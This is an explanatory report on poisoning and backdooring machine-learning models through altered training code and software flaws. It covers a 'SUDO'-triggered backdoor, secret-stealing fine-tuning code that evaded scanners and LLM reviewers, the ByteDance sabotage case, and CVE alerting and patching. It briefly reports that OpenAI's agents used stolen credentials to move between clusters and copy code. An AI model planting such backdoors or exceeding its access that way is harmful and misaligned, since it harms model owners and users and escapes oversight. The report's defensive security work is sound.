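An attacker may be more interested in the training data than in controlling the model. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) describes code that changes the loss and part of the model's design so that the finished model reveals which records it was trained on. If a model was trained on patients with a particular disease, this could reveal that someone has the disease. The altered code made the model memorise a set of artificial examples that stood for the real ones. By querying the model with these, an attacker could identify over 99% of the training records while wrongly picking out 0.1% of others. Average accuracy fell by less than 1%, and the usual privacy tests showed nothing unusual.

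Altered code can also recover the training data. In federated learning, people train a shared model on their own devices and send only the updates to a central server. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* that a server that supplies malicious training code can reconstruct up to 512 small pictures, or about 64 high-resolution ones, in one attack.

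### Does this work on large language models?

The largest model in the blind-backdoor experiments had 82 million weights and trained on a single machine. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used altered training code to plant a backdoor in a large language model during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which requires many machines. The closest results involve smaller language models and fine-tuning.

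*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who publishes a language model with malicious Python files that define its design. A company downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private text, on machines with no internet connection. The attacker's code looks for secrets in the text, such as access keys, and trains the model to repeat them in reply to particular queries. Once the company puts the model online, the attacker sends those queries to retrieve the secrets. Li, Zhou and colleagues also surveyed the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that almost half require users to run Python files supplied with the model to define its design.

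From a model with 3 billion weights, the attacker recovered between 98% and 100% of the secrets exactly, and the model did its real task almost as well as normal. Models with 7 and 8 billion weights gave similar results. The code hid the attack by adding a term to the loss that was always zero but still had a gradient, so the logged training loss looked close to normal. Four code scanners, including Bandit, raised no alerts. Li and colleagues also had two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, review the code 30 times in total, and neither recognised the attack.

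These results come from fine-tuning on one type of GPU, with artificial secrets that the researchers added to public datasets. The attack also has limited capacity. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text instead of 0.37%, it recovered only 67% of them from the smaller model. But the experiment shows that altered code can teach a modern language model hidden behaviour without changing the stored data.

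Training a model across several machines gives an attacker another way in. If a model is too large for one machine, engineers can divide its layers into stages, and each machine runs one stage and passes its results to the next. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker control of one middle stage out of four, where the attacker could not read the training text or the model's answers.

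The attacker first trained a private copy of the same starting model to answer harmful requests that ended with the word "SUDO", changing only the weights in that one stage. During the real training, on questions about finance, the attacker added a tenth of this change to the stage every 25 steps. The model still learned about finance almost normally, but adding "SUDO" to harmful requests lowered the share of safe replies from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of the requests. When the attacker instead added the whole change at the start, safety training erased the backdoor.

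Ersoy and colleagues assumed a network of machines with different owners. An intruder who took over one machine in a company's cluster might be in a similar position, but would need to know the starting model and which layers the machine held. The experiment used a model with only 1 billion weights. Large training runs usually keep several copies of each stage, and an attacker who altered one copy would make it differ from the others.

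Most other research on poisoning language models doesn't examine attacks on the training software. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explicitly assumes a central training system and a trusted provider of computing power. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies untrusted machines that train a model together by sharing answers to the same questions. Within 20 rounds, an attacker could make unwanted behaviour appear in more than 60% of the honest machines' answers by sending malicious text, without changing anyone's code.

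Code poisoning would probably work in pretraining too, because a model's weights depend on the text in each batch, regardless of whether that text came from the stored dataset or from altered code. If 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor, code that slips the same documents into the batches should have the same effect. The code would not need MGDA, because the model learns both the backdoor and ordinary text by predicting the next word. Swapping a few hundred documents also would not slow training measurably, whereas the code of Li and colleagues slowed it by 13.8%, which engineers would probably notice in a large and expensive run.

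Training on many machines doesn't prevent this either. Code on a single machine affects only that machine's share of the data, but every machine in a run normally installs the same libraries, so a flaw or malicious change in one library can affect the whole run.

Gaining access is probably the harder part of an attack. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) argues that outsiders typically can't reach the training data and systems of large language models, which makes traditional backdoor attacks difficult in practice. This is true of most outsiders, but the break-ins at Hugging Face and on exposed Ray clusters show that these barriers can fail. Insiders already have access. *AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of how to protect models from backdoors, warns of attackers who train a poisoned model separately and swap it for the real one, or who plant bugs in the training systems to slow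 a company down.

Once the code is running, a team may not notice that anything has changed. *TTrace* (2025) collected 11 accidental bugs in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, Nvidia's software for training large models, that had caused problems such as lower accuracy without an error message. Its checking tool then found three more in the latest versions, and Nvidia confirmed them all. *torchtest2* (2026) looked at 18 silent training errors from an earlier collection and found that testing the model before training could not catch 15 of them, which were in places like the data loader, the compiler and the transfers between GPUs.

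## Has a flaw in training software been used to poison a model?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case in which an outsider used a software flaw to plant a backdoor in a trained model. The closest documented case is from 2024, when an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, sabotaged colleagues' training runs. The intern already had access to the company's machines, and his critics do not accuse him of planting a backdoor.

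### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

The story became public on 18 October 2024, when messages on WeChat, China's main messaging app, alleged that destructive code had reached more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance responded the next day. Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* quotes the company as saying that an intern "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August.

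ByteDance denied any harm to its commercial projects, online services or large models. It also called the figures for GPUs and losses exaggerated but did not give a figure of its own, as Lv points out in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*.

ByteDance wrote in an internal memo on 5 November that the intern was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources, according to the Hong Kong news report *字節跳動解聘103員工 11人涉刑案立案 內部嚴查貪污與洩密行為* from HK01. The company said he had written and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack the team's training jobs, which wasted company resources.

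ByteDance then sued the intern, Keyu Tian, asking a Beijing court for 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract but rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026. The written judgment is not public, so the ruling does not settle what Tian's code did.

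It is also unclear whether he exploited a software flaw. Wu, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern used a vulnerability in Hugging Face to put destructive code into models the team shared. Lv treats this as a rumour, and neither reporter identifies the vulnerability.

Former colleagues similarly allege that Tian used checkpoints to gain access to machines and start attacks automatically. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned open letter protesting against a prize for one of Tian's papers, uses the term "login backdoors" for this. These would be ways into a computer, not behaviour trained into a model. They might not require a flaw in Hugging Face's software either, since a checkpoint saved with pickle can run commands whenever a job loads it.

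### Three accounts of the sabotage

Tian gave his account on a podcast in October 2026. Soon after, former colleagues published a long reply with excerpts of code that they attribute to him. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a Chinese article that compares the accounts, finds that they disagree on almost every point.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June to July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to July 2024 |
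| Why | Unhappy with how the team shared resources | To stop an intern who was shutting down other people's jobs | To get more computing power for his own project |
| How | Wrote and altered code | Used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze jobs | Altered PyTorch and model weights, and stopped jobs |
| What it affected | A research project | One intern's experiments | Two research projects |

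If Tian's version is right, this was not poisoning, because stopping a training job does not change what a model learns. If the colleagues are right, some of it was crude code poisoning, meant to make training fail rather than to give the finished model a particular behaviour.

ByteDance's dates make Tian's claim of ten days hard to believe, though the company is a party to the lawsuit. His explanation for the frozen jobs is also weak. He said he wanted to free GPUs for other people, but 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) argues that the attacks his colleagues describe left GPUs idle without releasing them.

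The colleagues' account has some support. 凤凰网科技 looked into three people who signed it and found that two were joint first authors of one of the affected projects. But the colleagues blame Tian for months of lost work, so they are hardly neutral, and no court has ruled on their technical claims. The alleged length of the attacks has also grown. In 2024 testimony translated in ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, people claiming to be former colleagues said they could trace the attacks back at least two months. The open letter and the 2026 account both put the total at around five months.

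### How the team found the altered code

The colleagues say the trouble began in March 2024 with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used no more than 100 GPUs. LlamaGen relied on T5, an existing language model, to process text. The colleagues allege that Tian added random noise to T5's weights, then rescaled them to keep their overall size the same. A check of only their overall size would have missed the change. LlamaGen's lead researcher eventually solved the problem by downloading T5 again from Hugging Face, but nobody worked out what had caused it.

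Between May and July, the failures moved to Goku, a much larger video-generation project. At first, training stopped every day or two. Later it could hardly run for two or three hours, and then the loss began to jump so often that the experiments were useless. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock. 虎嗅网, whose article relies mainly on the colleagues' account, adds that one machine in a hundred might malfunction and then work normally when engineers tested it alone. Tian allegedly attended the debugging meetings and adjusted the code based on what he heard.

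The breakthrough came by chance on 30 July, when a team member examining one machine noticed strange changes to PyTorch's data-loading code inside a container. According to the open letter, Git, the tool that normally records changes to code, did not track the files there.

The altered code decided which examples each machine would train on. Machines that share a dataset normally shuffle it with the same seed so that each can take a different part. The altered version used the time on each machine's clock as the seed, so the machines shuffled the data differently and could train on some examples several times while missing others.

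Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. Tian told the team's leader that he had just wanted to study the code. The next day, 31 July, another colleague found a collection of scripts in Tian's personal folder, and the team spent the day matching them to the failures of the previous months. ByteDance's security staff then questioned him.

A newer version of PyTorch would not have prevented this. The colleagues say Tian's scripts used administrator rights to replace PyTorch files already installed on the machines, which works on any version. In an interview with Lv, an industry insider blamed the lack of "permission isolation", meaning ByteDance had not properly limited what each person could access. People in the industry told ChinaTalk that a skilled intern could do this alone at a company with lax controls.

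### What outside attackers have done with their access

Outsiders have broken into many machine-learning systems, and they have mostly taken computing power, credentials and code, which are valuable whatever the model does. The ShadowRay attackers mined cryptocurrency on exposed Ray clusters and collected passwords and access keys. Whoever compromised the Ultralytics package also installed miners. Malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, stole credentials. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to move between clusters and copied private code. Both the ShadowRay attackers and OpenAI's agents could probably have altered models on Hugging Face, but neither is known to have done so.

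There is much better evidence that the agents were not interested in poisoning than there is for the people behind ShadowRay, whom nobody has publicly identified. Investigators can usually study only the traces an intruder leaves on the victim's machines, but in this case they could also study the attackers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned about the agents from six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

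Insiders may also want computing power. In September 2024 an engineer at a Beijing company deleted 89 terabytes of files, including training data and models. 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026) reports that he had agreed to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines without permission. Prosecutors concluded that he deleted the files to make room for it. His old login still worked on a cluster that his department had stopped using, and maintenance staff noticed the deletion only after 17 hours. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. The deletion stopped the company's training but did not poison a model.

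### Is poisoning rare, or does it go unseen?

One explanation for the lack of confirmed cases is that theft pays better than poisoning. A miner starts earning almost at once, and a thief can use or sell a stolen key without knowing anything about the victim's models. To profit from a backdoor, an attacker has to learn what the model is for, make sure the company uses the poisoned version, and then get the trigger into the model's input. This may take months and fail at any stage.

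The record fits this explanation well, at least for criminals who attack whatever they find exposed on the internet. But it is biased towards these attackers, because defenders can notice a cryptocurrency miner by its heavy use of processing power and its repeated contact with an outside server. An intelligence service or a competitor that wanted a backdoor in one company's model would have no reason to install a miner. The record is therefore weak evidence of how often more patient attackers try to poison models.

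The other explanation is that poisoning happens but few organisations could detect it. The ByteDance case is the best evidence for this. Its engineers knew something was wrong because their runs kept crashing, but they needed months to find the cause. Jiemian reported in 2024 that one of the company's machine-learning teams had investigated the problem but failed to explain it. In LlamaGen's case, the researcher fixed the fault without learning that anyone had tampered with the weights.

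A well-made backdoor would not have caused crashes, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that it need not lower a model's accuracy either. A team with such a model would have had no reason to watch its runs around the clock or read the code inside its containers.

Still, the ByteDance team caught the intern by finding a changed file, a login record and a folder of scripts, not by testing a model. An attacker who planted a backdoor by altering code could leave the same traces. Investigators have examined many compromised machine-learning systems and found miners and tools for stealing passwords. If attackers often planted backdoors as well, someone should by now have found the code for doing so on one of those machines. This argument is weaker for attackers who keep their scripts elsewhere and change the training code only in memory.

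How much the absence of known cases proves depends on how likely a poisoned model is to be discovered. If each one had a 50% chance of discovery, the chance that five attacks would all go undiscovered would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the lack of cases would be good evidence that attacks are very rare. If the chance of discovery were only 1%, even 50 attacks would have a 0.99⁵⁰, or roughly 60%, chance of all going undiscovered. Nobody has measured the actual chance of discovery. For quiet backdoors it is probably much closer to 1% than to 50%, since the usual accuracy tests miss them and people investigating a break-in have little reason to test the victim's models for hidden triggers.

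An organisation that discovers poisoning may also keep it quiet. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but made no public statement until 19 October, the day after the WeChat messages began to spread, and it issued that statement partly to correct the rumours. A company that found a backdoor before any rumours started would have less reason to announce it, particularly if customers were already using the model.

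## How do organisations learn that their training software has a flaw?

Companies may not disclose that a model was poisoned, but open-source maintainers publish notices about many of the flaws they fix. Few training teams read all these notices. Most rely on a scanner, a program that compares their installed packages with databases of known flaws. A scanner can miss a flaw if the database entry is wrong or if the package was left out of the scan.

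### From private report to alert

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the maintainers, so that they can fix it before attackers learn of it. The maintainers then publish a security advisory. For CVE-2025-32434, the flaw that let a TorchScript archive run code despite weights_only=True, they published the advisory in PyTorch's code repository on 17 April 2025, according to GitHub's page for the advisory.

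The next day at 15:19 UTC, GitHub, which hosts PyTorch's code and can issue CVE numbers, added the advisory to its public Advisory Database as GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6. The CVE record followed at 15:48, according to OSV, and the NVD entry at 16:15. The makers of Safety, a commercial scanner, added the flaw to their database the same day.

The Python Packaging Advisory Database, a community project, has its own entry, which appears in OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025). The entry's publication time matches NVD's to the second, so the time was probably copied from NVD and doesn't show when the Python entry appeared. OSV collects entries from public sources, including GitHub's database, the CVE records and the Python database, and converts them to one format. Each entry lists the other identifiers as aliases, so a scanner can report one flaw instead of three.

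PyTorch's maintainers released the fix in version 2.6.0 at the end of January 2025, about eleven weeks before the advisory. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-195* (2025), an entry of 31 March about a different flaw, already lists that version. Teams that had upgraded for other reasons were safe without knowing it, but those waiting for an alert had no warning until April. In the meantime, an attacker could have compared the old and new code and worked out what had changed.

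### An alert under the wrong name

A scanner reports a package if its name matches the one in the advisory and its version is older than the fixed one. PyTorch is listed as torch on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, so for CVE-2025-32434 the scanner looks for torch versions below 2.6.0.

GitHub's entry for CVE-2026-24747, the flaw in PyTorch's restricted reader, gave the wrong package name. OSV's copy lists the package as pytorch instead of torch. On PyPI, pytorch is a separate package with only two listed versions, 0.1.2 and 1.0.2. A scanner that relied on this entry would not have flagged torch 2.9.1, the last vulnerable version. The mistake also appeared in GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) and was still there in mid-May.

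GitHub had marked its entry for the flaw as reviewed, which should mean that a curator has matched the flaw to the right package. In *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), GitHub asks maintainers to use the package's name in the registry, not the project's name, and warns that if they get it wrong, "affected users may never be notified".

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) has the correct name. It is dated 27 January 2026, but that date again comes from NVD. A duplicate with the wrong name, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), dates from 7 July. If the database numbers its entries in order, the correct entry appeared after the duplicate, more than five months after the advisory. Scanners that used NVD's product list, which identified PyTorch correctly, could have found the flaw sooner.

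### What the scores measure

A large company may have hundreds of open alerts, so it needs some way to decide which to deal with first. The most common guide is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, someone answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and each answer has a numerical value. If the damage stays within the vulnerable program's own permissions, the formula is

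impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,

and the score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place. C, I and A are the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56 if high and 0 if there is none. AV is 0.85 if the attack works over a network, AC is 0.77 if it is simple, and PR is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account. UI is 0.85 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 0.62 if they do.

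CVE-2026-24747 is rated high in all three categories of harm and requires the victim to load a file. Its impact score of 5.87 and exploitability score of 2.84 give it an overall score of 8.8. The Python database's entry for CVE-2025-32434 has the same ratings but lists no action by the victim as necessary, so it scores 9.8. But that attack also required someone to load a file. The older flaw was probably more dangerous because it ran commands directly, but its higher score came from the mistaken rating for victim action.

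CVSS is also a poor guide to the risk of poisoning. GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) defines integrity in terms of what an unauthorised user could do by modifying data. Training data counts the same as any other file. Suppose a flaw lets an outsider change training data over the network but not read it or crash anything. Its impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and its exploitability is 3.89, so it scores 7.5. A flaw that only lets an outsider crash the same server also scores 7.5. The crash may delay the team by an afternoon, but changed training data could leave a backdoor in every model trained on it.

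The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists that flaw's estimate as 0.02% on 28 January and 0.05%, or one in 2,000, from 5 April. GitHub's page put the flaw in the 8th percentile, so the great majority of scored flaws had higher estimates.

A flaw can be severe and still be an unlikely target, so the two scores don't contradict each other. But EPSS gives everyone the same score, although a team that opens strangers' checkpoints every day is at greater risk from this flaw than a team that loads only its own. EPSS also relies on detected attacks, and an attacker who sends one malicious checkpoint to one company may leave nothing to detect.

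CVELogic labels the same flaw "Exploit Available" based on one tagged link. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 30 January. In that assessment, which appears in MITRE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), CISA also judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack but that a successful one would give them total control.

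### Training tools on CISA's list

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* is a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In June 2025 it had 1,360 entries. They included Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, but not PyTorch, MLflow or Ray, even though Oligo had reported attacks on Ray clusters more than a year earlier. A tool's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

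Two training tools, Ray and MLflow, were added to the list in August 2026. Ray was added for the flaw that let a malicious web page attack a developer's laptop. MLflow was added for CVE-2026-64849, which MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) describes. MLflow can send messages to a web address about events such as the arrival of a new model. It checked the address it was given but not any address that one redirected to, so an attacker without an account could make the server contact machines inside the company's network and read their replies. Version 3.15.0 fixed this.

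CISA added the MLflow flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August, two days after the flaw's publication. Federal agencies had until 2 September to deal with it, according to The DropTimes' *Actively Exploited MLflow Flaw Can Expose Cloud Credentials*, but three days for the Ray flaw. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that on 2 September CISA also listed flaws in LiteLLM, the workflow scheduler Kestra and JFrog's Artifactory. A training system may use any of these products, though none is a framework.

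The scores in the MLflow entry also understate the danger to models. Its CVSS ratings for harm are high for confidentiality but low for integrity, and CISA calls the impact partial. These ratings are reasonable for the flaw alone, but an attacker who used it to steal cloud credentials might then be able to replace checkpoints, much as Hawkins did on SageMaker.

### Finding out what is installed

A company can't act on an alert about Ray if it doesn't know it has Ray. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* notes that engineers often install Ray as a Python package inside a machine-learning environment, so it may not appear in an inventory of ordinary business applications. Field Effect, a security company, recommends looking for it on developers' computers, in containers and in cloud clusters.

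A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of all the packages in a piece of software, with their versions. To be useful for training, it has to cover everything in the finished container image, including indirect dependencies and copies of libraries bundled in other products, not just the packages an engineer asked for. For example, the flaw in Transformers that bypassed trust_remote_code affected only machines that also had the optional kernels package, and a complete SBOM would show which machines those were.

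Suppose the road-sign team's requirements file specifies torch 2.10.0. The team builds its container on an image that another department made in early 2025, which includes a separate Python environment with torch 2.5.1. The script that starts the training job uses the old environment by mistake. The team then scans for CVE-2025-32434.

| What the scanner examines | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
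| The project's requirements file | torch 2.10.0 | No alert |
| The image's operating-system packages | No PyTorch, because pip installed it | No alert |
| Python packages in the new environment | torch 2.10.0 | No alert |
| Python packages anywhere in the image | torch 2.10.0 and torch 2.5.1 | Alert |

The first three checks are accurate about what they examine, but the training job still runs the vulnerable version. Even the last check would miss that version if the other department had copied PyTorch's files without the record that pip stores beside them. To be certain, the team can have the training job log the version of PyTorch it has loaded.

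Version numbers don't always show whether software is affected, either. In the CVE record for CVE-2026-24747, Red Hat, which sells a machine-learning platform, marks one of its container images as affected and seven other components as unaffected. Three of the seven are training images whose names suggest they contain PyTorch 2.4, 2.5 and 2.8, all older than the fixed version. Red Hat may have had a good reason, such as adding the fix to an older version, but the record doesn't give one. A scanner that compares only version numbers would flag these three images, and the customer would have to ask Red Hat why it lists them as unaffected.

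### What scanners miss

Some dangers never produce an alert because they are intended features, such as pickle's ability to run code, HDF5's pointers to other files and PyTorch's open links between machines. Scanners can also miss a disputed flaw, as many did with Ray's lack of a login. An online service such as ZenML Cloud may fix a flaw that never gets a CVE number, so its customers depend on the company to tell them.

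Some databases include flaws without a CVE, but these entries can be unreliable. In August 2023 the security company Snyk (2023) listed a flaw for torch that concerned PyTorch's automated build system, where an attacker could run commands by giving a code branch a malicious name. Snyk later added a note that this was not a vulnerability. Upgrading torch would have been the wrong response anyway, because the problem was on the maintainers' side.

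Other alerts give teams no fixed version to install. OSV's *GHSA-rrmf-rvhw-rf47* (2025), for example, describes a low-severity memory flaw in torch that affects every version up to 2.12.0. A team has to record an exception or see the same warning in every scan. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-193* gives the last affected version as "2.6.0-NA", which is not a real PyTorch version, and has no list of affected versions that a scanner could use instead. Its text also describes the flaw as critical, but its score is 4.8, or medium.

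Duplicate entries add to the confusion. A listing by Vulners, a search service for flaws, shows that the Python database recorded one flaw in Airflow, a program that schedules data jobs, under two identifiers within the same minute. A tool that merges duplicates can lose information. If it combined the two Python entries for CVE-2026-24747 and kept only the wrong package name, users of torch would again get no alert.

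Malicious packages need separate records because the package itself is the problem, not a mistake in it. GitHub's Dependabot, which checks projects for vulnerable dependencies, used to warn about malicious packages only in npm, the JavaScript registry. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) announced on 28 July that Dependabot would also cover PyPI and other registries, using reports that the Open Source Security Foundation collects.

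These alerts are off unless a project's owner turns them on. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that the company publishes the reports without human review, because a package may be stealing passwords while a report waits in a queue. A false report could therefore label a popular, harmless package as malware. To limit the damage, GitHub stops an import that contains unusually many reports, and it can withdraw a whole batch at once.

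### More reports than reviewers

In April 2025, news of the PyTorch flaw reached most of the databases in about a day. Teams can no longer count on that speed. GitHub fell behind on reviewing advisories in May 2026, even though it published 1,560 reviewed advisories that month, compared with about 270 a month two years earlier. From mid-April 2026, reviews took about a week at first, and later several weeks for many advisories.

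Private reports through GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Advisories from individual projects rose even faster, from about 650 to more than 5,000 a week. Many advisories lack a package name or a range of affected versions, which a curator has to work out from the project's history. GitHub handles critical flaws first and does not skip checks, because false alerts would create their own risks. This is a sensible choice, but the wrong name for PyTorch passed review before the worst of the surge.

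Maintainers also have to sort through a growing number of reports. *Security line goes up*, by a Python developer (hugovk, 2026), shows that the team handling Python's security reports received fewer than ten a month in 2024 and around 40 a month in 2026. Many were ordinary bugs or not bugs at all, but someone had to read them to find out.

Staff at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE. NIST (2026), the agency that runs the NVD, announced on 15 April that they would now do this only for priority cases. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in early 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST also moved its backlog of CVEs from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score.

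NIST gives priority to flaws on CISA's list and flaws in software that the federal government uses or has classed as critical, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). A little-known library for reading medical images might meet none of these conditions until somebody attacks it. Its flaws will still have CVE numbers, but a scanner that depends on NVD's product lists may not connect them to the library. Anyone can email NIST to request the missing details.

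### Reporting duties in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are using. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

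The law will also apply to open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, to the extent that they take part in developing a product. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, says their duties begin on 11 December 2027. The PyTorch Foundation could be one of these stewards, but much of the software that training depends on comes from volunteers who have no such organisation supporting them.

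Training teams are unlikely to get alerts from this system, because the reports go to national response teams and ENISA, which can delay passing them on in exceptional cases. The duty to report also begins only when a manufacturer knows of an attack, so a flaw with no known exploitation, such as CVE-2026-24747, would not trigger it. The law may still help indirectly, because the 24-hour reporting deadline gives manufacturers a reason to keep track of the open-source libraries in their products.

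### A workable routine

A training team can start by producing an SBOM for every container image it builds and checking them all against OSV daily. Because GitHub's reviews can take weeks, it should also subscribe directly to advisories from the few projects that matter most, such as PyTorch, Ray and MLflow. It should follow CISA's list and notices from the companies that supply its container images, and turn on GitHub's malware alerts. Features that are unsafe by design won't appear in any of these feeds, so the team should keep its own list of them and review it when adding a new tool.

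CISA's rules for federal agencies are a useful model for deciding which flaws to fix first. In Binding Operational Directive 26-04, CISA (2026) told agencies to consider whether a system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. By these criteria, fixing CVE-2026-24747 could often wait, because training machines are rarely exposed to the internet and nobody is known to have used the flaw. A training team should therefore also consider whether the machine opens files from outsiders and whether it can write to training data or checkpoints.

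The person who runs the training platform should make the decision, with a named deputy for absences. The security team can watch the feeds but may not know which jobs load checkpoints from outside the organisation. A project leader does know, but has a deadline to meet and therefore a reason to put off the update. Two of the time limits below are taken from CISA, which set three days for Ray and two weeks for MLflow, and the rest are a matter of judgement.

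| Flaw | Decide within | Fix or block within |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using it, and they could reach the team's systems | The same day | Three days |
| It could allow code execution or changes to data on a machine that opens outside files or accepts outside connections | One working day | Two weeks |
| Any other flaw with a fix | One week | The next scheduled image build |
| No fix exists | One week | A written exception with a review date |

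CVE-2026-24747 would fall in the second row for a team that downloads checkpoints from strangers, and in the third row for a team that loads only its own checkpoints from a well-protected folder.

CISA's directive also requires agencies, in some cases, to check whether an attacker got in before they applied the patch. This check matters even more in training, because a patch doesn't repair models that have already been trained. If a team stores an SBOM with the records of each run, it can look up which models it trained with a vulnerable version of the software.

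## How long do flaws stay unpatched, and why?

An alert doesn't protect a team until someone installs the fix. A machine's exposure time runs from when attackers can first use a flaw to when the machine gets the fix. Nobody appears to have measured this for training clusters, since outsiders can't see which software they run. Researchers have instead studied what they can see, such as the versions that public projects request, download counts and servers open to the internet.

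### What researchers have measured

The study closest to training is *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, which checked 52 open-source language-model projects against 890 known flaws. Of the 33 projects that had a file specifying their dependencies, 25 allowed at least one vulnerable version. Hugging Face's Transformers library was the worst case, with 18 of the 22 specified versions vulnerable.

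These counts are rough, partly because the researchers treated a loose requirement, such as "2.0 or later", as vulnerable if any version in the range had a flaw, although an installer would normally choose the newest one. Exact requirements are better evidence, and 19.8% of those were for a vulnerable version. Across PyPI, *PyPitfall* (2025) found that 4,655 of 378,573 packages, or about 1.2%, explicitly require a package with a known flaw. That figure isn't directly comparable with 25 out of 33, because a language-model project lists about twelve requirements and one vulnerable range is enough for the project to be counted. Some of the 52 repositories may also be records of finished research that nobody still uses for training.

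The same study found that a median of 56.2 months passed between the first release that contained a flaw and the flaw's public disclosure, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. This interval mostly measures how long flaws go unnoticed. Fixes came much faster. Package maintainers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure, and when they fixed one afterwards, the median delay was 25 days. The language-model projects then adopted the fixed version after a median of 11 days, though the slowest update took 502. But only nine of the 52 projects had merged any security-related changes, so the 11-day median describes a small minority.

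When a fix is released before the flaw is disclosed, it protects only users who upgrade without a warning. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 flaws that were publicly disclosed at least a year after they first appeared in a project's records. The median time was 9 days to a patch and 619 days to public disclosure. The most common causes of delay were late reports to the US vulnerability database, misjudged severity and a lack of active maintenance. The sample was limited to flaws with long delays and drawn from open-source software in general, so it is not typical of frameworks. PyTorch had a shorter delay of the same kind in 2025, when eleven weeks passed between a fix and its advisory.

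Download counts suggest that many users stay on old versions even after an advisory. Keras 3.9.0, which fixed the first known way around safe_mode, came out on 5 March 2025. Digregorio and colleagues found that it was the most downloaded version over the next three weeks, but the next two, 2.15.0 with 1.1 million downloads and 2.13.1 with 900,000, both dated from 2023. No other 3.x version reached 500,000. The researchers call this a hint, not proof. Automated systems download the same version repeatedly, and a download doesn't show whether anyone opens strangers' models with it.

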